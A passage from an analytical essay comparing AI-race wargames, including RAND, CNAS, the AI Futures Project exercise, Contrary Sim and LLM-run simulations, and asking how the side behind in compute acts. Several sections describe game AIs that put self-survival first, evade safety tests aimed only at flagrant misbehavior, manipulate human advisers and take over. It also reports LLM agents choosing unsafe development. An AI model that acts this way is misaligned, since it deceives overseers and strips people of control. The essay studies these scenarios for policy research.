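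CNAS also recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene to keep China from reaching AGI. The possible measures range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and physical force. CNAS makes this recommendation alongside calls to keep American technology from helping China's AI development and to set up diplomatic channels with Beijing. When they met in May 2026, the two countries' leaders told their representatives to establish a channel for talks on AI, so players in a new exercise might be able to use one.

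RAND's format would suit studying when players choose to intervene. A facilitator could give them one piece of intelligence at a time: China completes a huge data center, a Chinese model matches the best American one, then a Chinese laboratory automates most of its research. After each, the players would vote on whether and how to act. Because a game takes two hours, RAND or CNAS could run it with dozens of groups. Half would be told that China still depends on foreign chips, and the other half that it makes enough of its own. If the groups facing a self-sufficient China chose force sooner, that would suggest that officials see export controls as an alternative to an attack.

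The evidence would have to be less clear-cut than in Two Moonshots. CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive at a single, observable moment, in which case officials would never receive a report that China was 12 months away. They might instead get conflicting estimates and inconclusive satellite imagery. An exercise that announces the threshold in its briefing would test whether officials are willing to intervene, but not whether they could recognize when to.

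A game with a scripted China is harder to use for testing how to intervene. Whether a cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory succeeds depends on what Beijing does next. It might give up, move the work underground, retaliate against American data centers or blockade Taiwan. If the designers choose the response, they decide in advance whether intervention is a good idea. A separate China team would make the exercise slower and more expensive, and its players might guess wrong about Beijing, but the American players would have to choose a measure knowing that another team would respond to it.

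## The AI Futures Project exercises

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI speeds up AI research so much that superhuman systems exist by the end of 2027. Its tabletop exercise is set in that world shortly before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The exercise includes China and the AI systems themselves as roles, which RAND's games on advanced AI do not. In one variant, China wanted to stop the race but could not get the United States to agree, and the AIs won.

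### How a session works

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team has run more than 30 iterations of the exercise, which takes four hours and suits 8 to 14 people. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. Some sessions run longer, and one player remembered theirs lasting more than six hours.

The story starts in April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any person, and China has stolen the model's weights and can run its own copy. The designers chose this moment because it was the last point in their scenario that felt anything like a robust prediction, and because they thought governments were unlikely to intervene in a major way before then. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an event notice from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance,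 describes another version that starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee.

The Montréal notice lists the roles as the US government, the leadership and the safety team of a leading AI company, China, the press and public, and the AIs. Players act as they think the real person or institution would. The facilitator, whom the notice calls "Reality", plays the rest of the world and decides contested actions, rolling dice when the outcome is uncertain. A turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months.

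Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, played the AI in one session and described it in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025). He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and got one that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good, though it was not evil. Its abilities then grew each round at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Adler notes that a real superintelligence would probably plan better than he did, so a human player may make the AI look too weak.

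By the April 2027 start, China has already stolen the leader's model, which is unusual for the side that is behind. In Intelligence Rising, a theft like this can erase the lead late in the game, but here China has already used up its fastest way to catch up. Its copy is as good as the original, but China has fewer chips to run it on.

Most sessions end with superintelligence. The designers report that cyberattacks always occur, that China "sometimes" invades Taiwan, and that a few games reach a third world war. They give no counts and don't say whether China invaded in response to chip controls.

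### Unpublished rules

The AI Futures Project has not published the rules of the exercise. Anyone who wants to run it fills in a form. The team looked for a developer in *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* (2025), and an interested game maker asked for a write-up and said the existing summary had very little about the mechanics. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked the team to open-source the rules.

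Several gaps limit what the exercise can show about the side behind. The public record doesn't give each role's starting compute, the odds that the AI draws each kind of goal, any rule for export controls, or the link between chips and progress. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that America had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China 15 percent, which is probably close to the starting split. If AI abilities follow the forecast whatever happens, a chip ban can change who leads but not when superintelligence arrives. A facilitator could slow the clock after a large loss of compute, but players would have to guess by how much. The player who recalled the six-hour session wished for more faithful responses to creative strategies than a game master can improvise in the time available.

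Materials for one adaptation are public. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, rewrote the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement, who played it in Warsaw in September 2025. The group reports in *AGI animals wargame* that the United States tightened its chip controls, and China sped up domestic chip production and signed a deal with the European Union for chip components. A short agreement to pause AI development collapsed, and China began stockpiling food for war. This is a rare description of a China team facing new export controls, but it comes from a single game, and the players had gathered to discuss farming.

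### Two games about a pause

A participant in two other variants published a short account of them. The participant kept their own role secret under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not identify who was there. Each variant made one government more worried about AI and more competent than the participant expected it to be in reality.

In the variant called "Plan A", the American government led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. China had little influence over the terms. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not back the proposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

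The AI Futures Project has since given the same name to its main policy proposal. In *AI 2040* (2026), the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, while dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The proposal drew partly on tabletop exercises, and its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor, explains that the US government seeks the deal after several alarming advances convince it that it has no control while the race continues.

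In both the game and the proposal, the stronger country wants to stop. The other variant, "Optimal China", comes closer to testing what the weaker country can do if the stronger one does not. This time China was the cautious and competent government, and it considered both an AI takeover and American dominance through AI unacceptable. Everyone else, including the leading companies, the AI safety community and Europe, behaved as the players expected them to in real life.

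The AIs won easily. The participant attributes this to China having much less leverage than the United States when it pushes for a pause, because it has less compute and less international influence. China can be ahead on safety, put all its resources into closing the compute gap, and still have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that don't care about the risk of an AI takeover.

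The AI in this game sought power but observed some ethical limits. American companies' safety tests mostly looked for flagrant misbehavior, which this AI would have avoided, so they missed its power-seeking. That probably weakened China's case that the United States should give up its lead, because the companies with the best access to the AI had found no evidence of danger.

The AIs also gained influence by persuading people. Past a certain level of capability, everyone with power needed an AI adviser, and the AIs exploited any conflict between humans. The participant doubts that real systems will be as persuasive as the ones in these games. If they are not, a cautious China might have more time than it had here.

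### Closing the compute gap in nine months

The Optimal China game began about nine months before superintelligence. If the world had 100 units of compute, the United States would have 75 and China 15, in line with the designers' estimate. To catch up in nine months, China would have to add 60 units, or almost 7 a month, even if the United States added none. Neither Huawei's current output nor a new chip factory could supply that in time.

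National totals may exaggerate the gap, though, because a race depends on how much compute each side puts into a single project. The AI Futures Project expects China to combine about 10 of its 15 units in one national effort, while the leading American project has 15 to 20. If China pooled all 15 units, it would match the low end of that range without making or smuggling any more chips.

But compute can become more concentrated on the American side too. Another person involved in the game reported that OpenAI's data centers ran 20 percent of the world's AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. If compute followed the same pattern and China had pooled all 15 of its units, its compute would have fallen from three-quarters of the leading company's to less than a third. During one phase the company did not release its best model to the public, so a single AI with nearly half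 the world's compute was far ahead of the rest.

The short horizon also makes export controls matter less. If the world adds 3 units a month and China normally receives 15 percent of them, a complete ban lasting nine months deprives it of about 4 units. An American offer to lift the ban would be worth equally little. But if the two countries agreed to a long pause, the same share would come to 27 units over five years, almost twice China's starting stock. Chip sales could therefore be a useful part of a deal even though neither side would gain much by fighting over them in the last nine months.

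### When a deal is possible

The participant's argument about leverage depends on what each country expects to get without a deal, and an invented example can test it. Suppose each government cares only about its share of the long-run benefits of AI. If the two countries race, the United States beats China with probability 0.9, and the winner takes everything unless the AI takes over, in which case both get nothing. If they agree to pause, the pause is safe with probability 0.95. Otherwise, something such as a secret project goes wrong and both get nothing.

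In the first case, both governments put the risk of a takeover during a race at 30 percent, so racing is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 to the United States and 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to China. A pause that gives the United States a share *s* is worth 0.95*s* to it and 0.95(1 − *s*) to China. The United States gains from the pause if *s* is above 0.63/0.95, or about 0.66, and China gains if *s* is below 1 − 0.07/0.95, or about 0.93. Both gain if *s* is between those two figures.

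If the United States puts the takeover risk at zero while China still puts it at 30 percent, racing is worth 0.9 to the United States, which will want a share of about 0.95 to stop. China will concede no more than 0.93, so no deal is possible, however skillfully it negotiates.

A deal is possible only if the values the two countries expect from racing add up to less than 0.95, the value of the pause. They add up to 0.70 in the first case, which leaves 0.25 to share, and to 0.97 in the second, which rules out a deal.

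| Situation | Smallest share the US accepts | Largest US share China accepts | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both put takeover risk at 30% | 0.66 | 0.93 | Yes, a lot |
| The US puts it at zero | 0.95 | 0.93 | No |
| The US puts it at zero, but its chance of winning the race is 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.85 | Yes, barely |
| Both put it at 30%, but China insists on 40% of the benefits | 0.66 | 0.60 | No |

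The first row resembles Plan A. If the American government makes the offer, it can propose a split of 92 percent for itself and 8 percent for China, and China does better by accepting than by racing. That fits the participant's view that China would take almost any deal that gave it some share of the future.

The second row only just matches the participant's explanation of Optimal China. In this example, some deal is possible if Washington puts the risk of a takeover at a little over 2 percent or higher, so the arithmetic alone would rule out an agreement only if the American government were almost completely unconcerned about that risk.

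China's instructions may have mattered as much as America's indifference. They gave China a strong reason to want a pause but ruled out the terms on which it was most likely to get one. A China that finds American dominance unacceptable can't settle for 8 percent. If it insists on 40 percent, as in the last row, even an American government that puts the takeover risk at 30 percent does better by racing, and would have to put the risk at about 37 percent to accept.

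The published plan gives China access to American algorithms and gives Chinese companies time to catch up. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing, however, would see a deal that kept a decisive American advantage as containment. Friedman doubts that any deal would be acceptable to both governments, even if both fear AI.

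The example may be too pessimistic because it assumes that doubling a country's share always doubles its value. Most governments would probably prefer a guaranteed half of the benefits to an even chance of everything or nothing, which would leave more room for a deal. The example may also be too optimistic about promises, because China has to trust the United States to hand over the agreed share years later, when it may no longer need China's cooperation. If China expects to receive only half of its agreed share, it will ask for twice as much.

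### Could China have been bolder?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, agreed that China's position was rough but thought it could have played more aggressively. He would like to rerun the variant with China pushing harder for a deal early on.

The compute figures support him on the timing. A promise by China to stop racing loses value as the leading American company gathers a larger share of the world's chips, because China becomes a less serious competitor. Nine months is also only three to nine turns, since each turn covers one to three months. If China spends the first two turns building up its compute before it makes an offer, it may use most of its time to improve its position very little.

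A bolder China could get a narrow deal without catching up. In the third row of the table, such a deal becomes possible when the American chance of winning falls from 0.9 to 0.8, even though Washington still sees no risk of a takeover. China could try to lower that chance by pooling its compute, sabotaging American projects or credibly threatening data centers. Or it could try to raise Washington's estimate of the takeover risk, for example by testing the stolen model itself and publishing the results. The second approach needs far less compute and seems better suited to a country that is ahead on safety.

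Threats would have been dangerous in this game because the AIs could use a conflict between the two governments to gain power. The threats might also not have been credible. If China's main fear was losing control of AI, it would have been threatening to start the kind of crisis in which that was most likely to happen, and an American player could reasonably have called the bluff. It is hard to guess from a single session whether an early threat would have led to a treaty or a war, especially when the AI drew its goals at random.

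### Missile strikes and Taiwan's output

During the game, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centers and much of the world's compute with them. The participant does not say who fired the missiles. Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, then became even more important, because one month of its production was now a larger share of the world's compute.

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and Taiwan makes 3 more each month, or 3 percent of the stock. If strikes destroy four-fifths of each country's compute, 20 units remain, and the same monthly output is 15 percent of the stock. Suppose also that China then seizes Taiwan's factories, keeps them running and receives everything they make, while the United States gets no new chips from anywhere.

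| | Before the strikes | After the strikes |
|---|---|---|
| World compute stock | 100 | 20 |
| United States | 75 | 15 |
| China | 15 | 3 |
| One month of Taiwan's output, as a share of the stock | 3% | 15% |
| Months for China to draw level if it gets all that output | 20 | 4 |

After the strikes, the United States still has five times as much compute as China, but the gap has shrunk from 60 units to 12. Taiwan's chip production could close that gap in four months instead of 20. Because the game starts nine months before superintelligence, seizing Taiwan becomes a plausible way for China to catch up, when before it was hopeless. The United States has just as much reason to hold the island, since receiving all of Taiwan's chips for those four months would increase its advantage from five times China's compute to nine times.

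China would find this harder in practice. Even if it could keep TSMC's factories running, it would need buildings and electricity to use the new chips. Having just lost its data centers to missiles, it would have to protect or hide the new ones. The United States could also destroy the factories, which would leave both countries with whatever chips had survived.

A game with a single research score would probably have no rule that makes new chips more valuable after the strikes. Someone in the AI Futures exercise noticed the connection between the strikes and the value of new chips, but it is unclear whether the rules track existing chips and new supply separately or the participants worked it out themselves.

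The participant adds that the same shift could happen without an attack. If researchers found a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip, existing chips would suddenly lose much of their value, and whoever controlled the factories for the new chips would have the advantage. This would give a country with few chips a far better opportunity than trying to match its rival's data centers.

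The episode also bears on the AI Futures Project's recommendation in *AI 2040* that countries deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each could destroy the other's computing power. The threat is meant to deter countries from breaking the agreement, but it is less of a deterrent to a country that expects to control the supply of new chips afterward, since that country would rebuild first. To deter both sides equally, the arrangement would have to cover chip factories as well as data centers.

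## Newer role-plays with scored goals or AI referees

The AI Futures Project keeps the rules of its exercise private, but the teams' goals and starting scores for a shorter game set in the world of *AI 2027* are online. Contrary Research, the research arm of the venture capital firm Contrary, wrote the shorter game for a retreat, and an AI system referees it. Contrary doesn't appear to have published any results, so the game shows only how its rules treat the side behind. Two other recent designs have brief reports of play: The Endgame, a live game for about 40 people, and a simulation in which language models run the AI companies.

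### Contrary's China team

Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* has five teams: the United States, China, a European coalition, and two American companies, the market leader OpenBrain and its safety-focused rival Prometheus. Each team has a secret objective. In each of six rounds, the teams negotiate and then secretly submit one to three actions in their own words. An AI game master resolves all the actions together, narrates the results, and updates each team's four scores, which range from 0 to 100. Teams see only their own scores until the end, when the team with the highest composite score wins.

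Each round of the game has a 30-second briefing and three two-minute phases for open talks, private talks and writing actions, so six rounds take 39 minutes plus the game master's processing time. Players have only two minutes to write a national strategy, so they will probably borrow from the sample actions, which include an emergency ban on chip exports to China and $15 billion for domestic chip factories.

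The China team is told to close the compute gap and to avoid being locked out of AI by American export controls. Contrary Research's *People's Republic of China*, the team's briefing, gives these scores:

| China's score | Start | What drives it | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute parity | 35 | Chip production, efficient algorithms, stolen model weights | 70: the gap is effectively closed |
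| Strategic autonomy | 55 | Chip factories, talent, data, energy | 80: China is "sanction-proof" |
| Economic growth | 60 | GDP, trade, domestic prosperity | None |
| Global influence | 50 | Partner countries, technology exports, alternatives to Western institutions | None |

The rules don't explain how the composite works. If it is a simple sum, China starts with 200 points. The scores in Contrary Research's *United States Government* and *OpenBrain* each add up to 260, and those in its *Prometheus AI* add up to 240. China needs 35 more points of compute parity and 25 more of strategic autonomy to reach its two thresholds, which would raise its total to 260, the same as the US team's starting total.

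### Why factories and theft pay

A chip factory is the most attractive investment for China because it can raise both compute parity and strategic autonomy. Stolen weights raise only compute parity, but they may do so much sooner. They count because the compute parity score, despite its name, measures how close China is to matching American AI capability. A China team could therefore reach 70 with an excellent stolen model and very few chips to run it on. China had roughly this problem in the AI Futures exercise.

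The setup also makes stealing model weights the obvious move for China. China has agents inside American laboratories, and OpenBrain's briefing says its security would stop only amateurs. The introduction that all players read describes China stealing model weights in a cyberattack in early 2027, and presents this as part of the course the world is already on. A China team that steals the weights in the second round is therefore carrying out an event it has already read about.

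The China briefing warns that getting caught would be catastrophic, but the only specific consequence it mentions is damage to China's global standing. The rules illustrate score changes with a gain of 12 and a loss of 8. If China gained 12 points of compute parity from a theft and lost 8 points of global influence when it was exposed, it would still gain 4 points overall. The game master could impose a much harsher penalty.

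Buying American chips is less attractive. Imports aren't listed among the drivers of compute parity, although the game master might well count them, and relying on them could lower strategic autonomy. The US team has a reason not to sell, because its strategic lead, which starts at 75, depends partly on export controls. It can tighten or loosen them "at will" during the game, but loosening them would probably lower its score. Both teams may therefore avoid a chip deal even if it would reduce the risk of a conflict.

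That matches Beijing's limits on H200 imports in 2026, but not Washington's decision to allow the sales. Contrary's game has no chipmaker to lobby for exports and no Taiwan team. The US briefing lists effective control over the supply of advanced chips, through TSMC, among the team's assets, but in the CNAS game the Taiwan players refused to give the United States that kind of control.

China also has a chip stockpile that runs out in about two years, which ought to make the team hurry. How urgent this is depends on the game's length, and the rules are inconsistent about that. By the stated dates, mid-2026 to mid-2028, the stockpile lasts until the end. But six rounds of about six months each, also in the rules, make three years, so the chips would run out after round four. Either way, a new factory would take years to replace them. The team could still gain from announcing one if the game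 master awards points for the program before it produces anything.

None of China's four scores measures whether its AI is safe, while the US team and Prometheus each have a score for this. In Intelligence Rising, players portrayed China as at least as careful as the United States, but the same people might neglect safety in this game because it earns them no points. Contrary's briefing also describes China as willing to take risks that democracies cannot, so a China team that gambles may only be following its briefing.

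### What an AI referee changes

A language model can rule differently on the same actions, so Contrary's claim that its game has no luck because it has no dice is doubtful. But an AI referee is easier to study than a human one, because it can judge the same round repeatedly without remembering its earlier rulings. Contrary could save a round, have the game master resolve it a hundred times, and check how often a factory program succeeds and how many points it earns. Contrary has not published such a test or the instructions it gives the game master.

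Some models are worse at keeping score than at narrating the result. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, could follow a simple AI race. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent of those that asked it to reconstruct the current state of the game and 22 percent of those about how the state would change. The best current models are far more capable, but the result is still a good reason to have ordinary software do the arithmetic, as Pham and colleagues did in the actual races.

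Better models can fix bad arithmetic, but they would still have to guess whether $15 billion would buy a working chip industry in time, as a human facilitator does. One compromise is to have people make the rulings. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes a teaching wargame in which faculty members discussed the students' moves and used a language model to add detail to their rulings. One of them announced the main results immediately, and a detailed report followed 30 to 60 minutes later. That would be too slow for Contrary's game, but it would let players dispute rulings with a person.

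### The Endgame

The Endgame had no rules for holding or trading compute. D. Scott Phoenix, a technology entrepreneur, tested the game in Berkeley in the first half of 2026, shortly before he was due to present it to AI executives at a conference. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer who took part, describes teams of about three playing companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the US and Chinese governments, investors, the public and the AI itself. The teams made deals and took actions over three rounds, and the game master decided the results.

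OpenAI's players could declare that they were releasing a new model, and China's could declare a cyberattack. Only the players' restraint and the game master's judgment limited how much a team could attempt in a turn. The designer didn't know whether a player could build chip factories in the Texas desert as a single action, or do that and something else as well. China could be behind in such a game only if the players remembered to act as though it were.

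The United States and China went to war early in the game. The designer's essay doesn't say who started the war or whether chips had anything to do with it, so it tells us little about how a country behaves when short of compute. The choice of teams may have made war more likely. Phoenix had removed the European Union because its players had little to do, and the designer suspected that having only two governments presupposes a conflict between them. After two rounds of grumbling, the players representing the public tried to launch a coup in the United States, but the game ended before the outcome was decided.

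The player who wanted better rulings in the AI Futures exercise had the same complaint about The Endgame, which lasted about an hour and a half, with 30 minutes per round. The 40 players formed about 13 teams of three, so if the game master spent half of each round on rulings, each team got a little over a minute. An elaborate plan to smuggle chips would have been hard to judge fairly in that time. Even so, the player thought they had learned about as much as in the much longer AI Futures session.

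The designer wants to build a successor that limits teams' actions through five resources: chip fabrication, infrastructure, compute, talent and capital. Fabrication would be slow and expensive to acquire, would start in particular places, and would be devastating to lose. Companies would use compute to run their existing models and train new ones. Separating fabrication from compute would let the game distinguish the flow of new chips from the existing stock. The designer is less sure about including TSMC as a team, because its players might have nothing to do except make chips and avoid being destroyed by China. The Taiwan players in the CNAS game had plenty to bargain over, which suggests that this worry is exaggerated.

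### Language models in charge of the companies

In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation*, which its designers posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind, and a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek. The four models compete for compute, capital and influence. The designers took their race mechanics mainly from a study of language models in simulated nuclear crises, apparently *AI Arms and Influence* (2026).

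Each turn represents a year. No one plays the United States or China. The two countries' compute pools grow automatically, and scheduled events such as tariffs can make chips more expensive. Each company then proposes up to two actions from a list of seven without seeing its rivals' proposals. It can buy compute, expand its country's infrastructure, invest, build influence, publish a narrative, weaken a competitor's influence or lobby its government. If companies ask for more compute than their country has, each gets a proportional share.

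The list includes no export ban, chip factory, smuggling or theft. Chip restrictions can affect the race only through the starting values and the scheduled events, so neither side can bargain over them. DeepSeek can't do most of what China teams did in other games. It also can't build up in secret, because in the published version the agents always tell each other the truth about their actions.

A company earns money in proportion to its compute multiplied by its influence, which strongly disadvantages the side behind. If an American company has three times DeepSeek's compute and twice its influence, it earns six times as much from the market and can spend the money on more compute.

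Another rule favors DeepSeek. AI companies can use at most half of the American compute pool but up to 80 percent of the Chinese one, and three American companies split their share while DeepSeek is the only company drawing on China's. If the United States has 75 units of the world's compute and China has 15, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the American companies could hold 37.5 units, or 12.5 each on average, and DeepSeek could hold 12. China would have far less compute than the United States, but DeepSeek could have almost as much as a typical American rival. That is a much better position than China had in the AI Futures exercise.

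### What the DeepSeek agent did

The designers ran dozens of three-year games. They report that DeepSeek consistently became more transparent and more democratic, apparently against the values they had assigned to it. They aren't sure why, but suggest that the game's design may encourage good behavior, or that China may benefit if American companies slow down to work on safety. They don't report how much compute DeepSeek bought, so it is unclear whether it was also trying to catch up.

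The scoring offers a simpler explanation. Each company's score combined a formula that rewarded resources with a jury's rating of how well aligned its behavior was. Agents bought compute and invested when the designers gave more weight to the formula, while honest communication and restraint in the compute race scored better when the jury counted for more. An agent with little compute could reasonably look for points from the jury, and becoming more transparent was probably an easy way to get them.

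The jury consisted of Claude, GPT and Gemini, so all of the four players except DeepSeek had a model from the same family among the judges. The designers found that Claude improved most relative to its starting position. That may reflect good play or generous scoring, and running the same games with unrelated judges would help to tell which.

At first, the judges GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also made numerical errors when enforcing resource limits, which the designers fixed by switching to newer or larger models. Three turns are too few to show whether DeepSeek would have stayed cooperative as its rivals' lead grew, and the designers make no claims about the long run.

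### Trailing agents in simpler experiments

The races that Pham and colleagues studied have no countries or chips, but they show how much a trailing agent's behavior can depend on its instructions. In each round, a company chooses safe development, which advances it by 1 step, or unsafe development, which advances it by 1.5 and earns it more right away. The company in front at the end wins a large prize. The more often the winner chose unsafe development, the more likely it is to suffer a setback that wipes out everything it earned, including the prize. Companies that finish behind face no setback, so a trailing company risks nothing by choosing unsafe development unless it catches up.

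In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, as the rules would encourage. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as having a strong appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, to 50 percent when last and 63 percent when leading. GPT-5.4-nano, given no personality, chose unsafe development about 85 percent of the time in any position. These are small models, and larger ones may behave differently. Still, a sentence about the executive's character changed whether being behind made the agent bolder or more careful, and Contrary's description of China as a risk-taker could do the same to an AI player.

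Whether AI agents seek a deal with the other side also depends on what their designers ask for. For *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) used public records to create 13 agents representing governments and companies affected by the October 2022 chip controls. Acting alone, the US government's agent sought to extend the controls to the weaker chips Nvidia had designed for China. The chipmakers' agent then offered it data on China's progress toward replacing American chips, in return for faster licenses and legal protection for compliant sales. The government's agent agreed to adjust the thresholds instead of simply tightening them. Sullivan's White House exercise left out this kind of lobbying.

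None of the 77 coalitions that the agents formed included both the American and Chinese sides. When Le and colleagues instructed the agents to work with the other side, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. They attribute the difference to the instruction and caution that public records capture lobbying and official statements better than private negotiations. If a China agent never asks for chips in return for restraint, it may be because nobody told it that it could.

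## How far the rules shaped the choices of the side behind

Comparing these exercises can show which moves players made under very different rules and which they made only when a particular rule encouraged them. It can't isolate the effect of a single rule, because any two of the exercises differ in more than one way. In the table below, the number after each name is the number of games, and the last column describes American players where the United States was behind or feared it soon would be.

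| Exercise | Compute | Export controls | Who plays China, and its goal | Time left at the start | Who adjudicates | Main moves of the side behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising (43) | Part of one research score | No rule, but a team could write a ban as a move | Mostly Western players; build transformative AI safely or dominate in one kind of power | Usually 10 to 14 years | Facilitator with dice | Chip investment, recruiting, theft, seizing TSMC, attacks on the front-runner |
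| CNAS chip game (1) | Yearly chip output and demand | Sanctions were a possible move | A team of experts; gain the upper hand without war | 4 years | CNAS staff | Buying stakes, recruiting, joint research, trade pressure |
| RAND chip exercise (two scenarios) | Factory capacity | Premise: China bans sales to the US | Nobody; RAND scripted it | Weeks until chips run short | Facilitators | Considered stockpiles, rationing and new factories |
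| RAND Two Moonshots (6) | As in the real world | Current policy, which players could advise changing | Nobody; the script has China seek AGI | 12 months | Nobody; scripted second turn | Favored capital, looser energy rules and more data |
| RAND Cyber Surprise (6) | As in the real world | Current policy | Nobody; the script has China lead in cyber AI | None; China already leads | Nobody; scripted second turn | Announced for a later report |
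| AI Futures, Plan A (1) | Rules unpublished | No published rule | A player; goal unpublished | Unpublished | Facilitator with dice | A counterproposal, then a pause on American terms |
| AI Futures, Optimal China (1) | Installed chips and new supply both mattered | No published rule | A player; prevent both an AI takeover and American dominance | About 9 months | Facilitator with dice | Building up compute, seeking a pause |
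| AGI animals wargame (1) | Rules unpublished | A US move | Leaders of the animal movement; goal unpublished | Unpublished | Facilitator | Domestic chips, a deal with Europe, food stockpiles |
| The Endgame (1) | No rule | No rule | A team of about three; no formal goal | Three rounds | Game master | War, though it is unclear who started it |
| Contrary Sim (no reported games) | A score for matching American AI | A US move | A team; close the gap and avoid a lockout | 2 to 3 years | AI game master | None reported |
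| Multi-agent simulation (dozens) | National pools and company holdings | Scheduled events that raise chip prices | No government; a DeepSeek model plays DeepSeek for points | 3 years | Software and a jury of models | More transparency |

### Moves that appeared under many rules

Building chip factories is the least surprising move and the one that depends least on the rules. China teams tried it in Intelligence Rising, where a factory adds to a general research score, and in the animal movement's game, after the United States had tightened its controls. American players considered it too when RAND cut off their supply. Players who lose access to chips want to make their own, whatever their nationality and however the game counts chips. The rules mostly affect whether a factory helps, which it can in a game with two-year turns but not in one that ends after nine months.

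Recruiting is nearly as common. Intelligence Rising's single score makes recruiting especially attractive, but the China team in the CNAS game also recruited foreign talent, even though that game tracked chips separately.

Purchases are much rarer. The CNAS team bought stakes in TSMC and ASML. This was easier because players could name a company as the target of an action and no one played the shareholders. The games about advanced AI had no team playing a company that sells chips, and their published accounts don't mention a China team buying chips. When Le and colleagues included the chipmakers, their agents lobbied for faster licenses. The other games probably lack purchases more because no one played the sellers than because of what Beijing would want.

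China teams invaded Taiwan in both Intelligence Rising and the AI Futures exercise. The two games have different facilitators and handle time differently, and new chip supply seems to count separately in the second, so teams can choose to invade even when a game doesn't use a single research score. Both games do allow force, have a goal that one side can reach first, and draw many of their players from the fairly small group of people who worry about AI risk. Players can also see a reason to invade that doesn't come from the rules. CNAS estimates that control of Taiwan's chip plants and engineers would give China about half of the world's chipmaking capacity and almost all of the most advanced capacity.

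### Moves that needed a particular rule

Theft depends on whether the scarce thing can be copied. In Intelligence Rising, a team could copy a rival's model and use it without owning more chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that many players also seemed to think using cyber power violated fewer norms than using military force, so a team could steal from a rival and still negotiate with it in the next turn. In the CNAS game, the scarce thing was a working factory, which can't be copied the way a model can, and the reported moves of the China team don't include theft. The AI Futures Project and Contrary both wrote a Chinese theft into their background stories, so a theft in those games is little evidence of what players would have thought of on their own.

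Players can attack a front-runner only if they can tell who it is. In Intelligence Rising, they can find out through public research or a successful hack. The fear of coming second doesn't depend on a win condition, since it also appeared in Two Moonshots, which had none, although the players there were only giving advice.

A game's rules can make a player desperate, as one military wargame shows. According to a report on a Taiwan conflict game republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), teams used nuclear weapons in eight cases. In seven of them, a China team facing defeat by conventional forces on Taiwan decided to "gamble for resurrection", meaning that it took a big risk because it expected to lose anyway. In the eighth, a US team mistakenly believed it was losing. The report attributes the pattern partly to the game's models of conventional combat. If those models had been more favorable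 to the Chinese side, the same people with the same instructions would presumably have been desperate less often. In Intelligence Rising, a faster technology tree may have a similar effect because it gives the side behind less time for patient strategies.

Of the choices open to the side behind, bargaining is the most sensitive to the rules. The US team can't offer to lift export controls if the designers have fixed them in advance, and each side needs a reason to believe the other's promises. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator could choose whether to check for cheating on treaties, and cheating was harder if the teams had put effort into verification. Skipping the check made promises more reliable.

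None of the published accounts of these games describes a China team offering restraint in return for chips, an obvious trade for a country short of them. In the "Singapore Agreement" game, China asked for know-how and researchers instead. Players may assume Washington would refuse, or they may need a hint to cooperate with the other side, as Le and colleagues' AI agents did.

### Natural comparisons

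The AI Futures Project's Plan A and Optimal China come closest to a controlled comparison. The humans won easily in Plan A, where the American government wanted a pause, and the AIs won easily in Optimal China, where the Chinese government wanted one. But China's briefing in Optimal China also ruled out American dominance, and therefore many possible compromises. The AI's goals came from a random draw, and some of the players may have been different.

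With only one game of each variant, the difference in results could also easily be luck. If the choice of variant made no difference and humans won half of all games, depending on the AI's goals and the dice, they would still win Plan A and lose Optimal China in a quarter of paired games. The participant's explanation, that China had much less leverage, is better evidence than the result. That imbalance would probably reappear if the project ran the games again, but it might not decide the outcome every time.

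Cyber Surprise puts Americans behind, so it could help show whether China teams behave as they do because they are playing China. But its participants advise a president instead of commanding a country, play officials from their own political system, face no opposing team that can retaliate, and still have more chips than China. Because of these differences, a recommendation to steal or sabotage the Chinese system would not be enough to show that anyone would do so from behind. Any of the differences could also be the reason if participants turn out to be more restrained than the China teams in Intelligence Rising.

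Intelligence Rising offers a better check because the American and Chinese blocs played under the same rules in the same games. Both stole research, and both attacked when the other was about to win, so neither move has to be explained by how Beijing thinks. The comparison can separate the effect of playing China from the effect of being behind, but it can't show what Chinese players would have done, because most of the players on both sides were Westerners. It is also rough, because nobody counted how often each bloc attacked or was behind.

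### Who plays China

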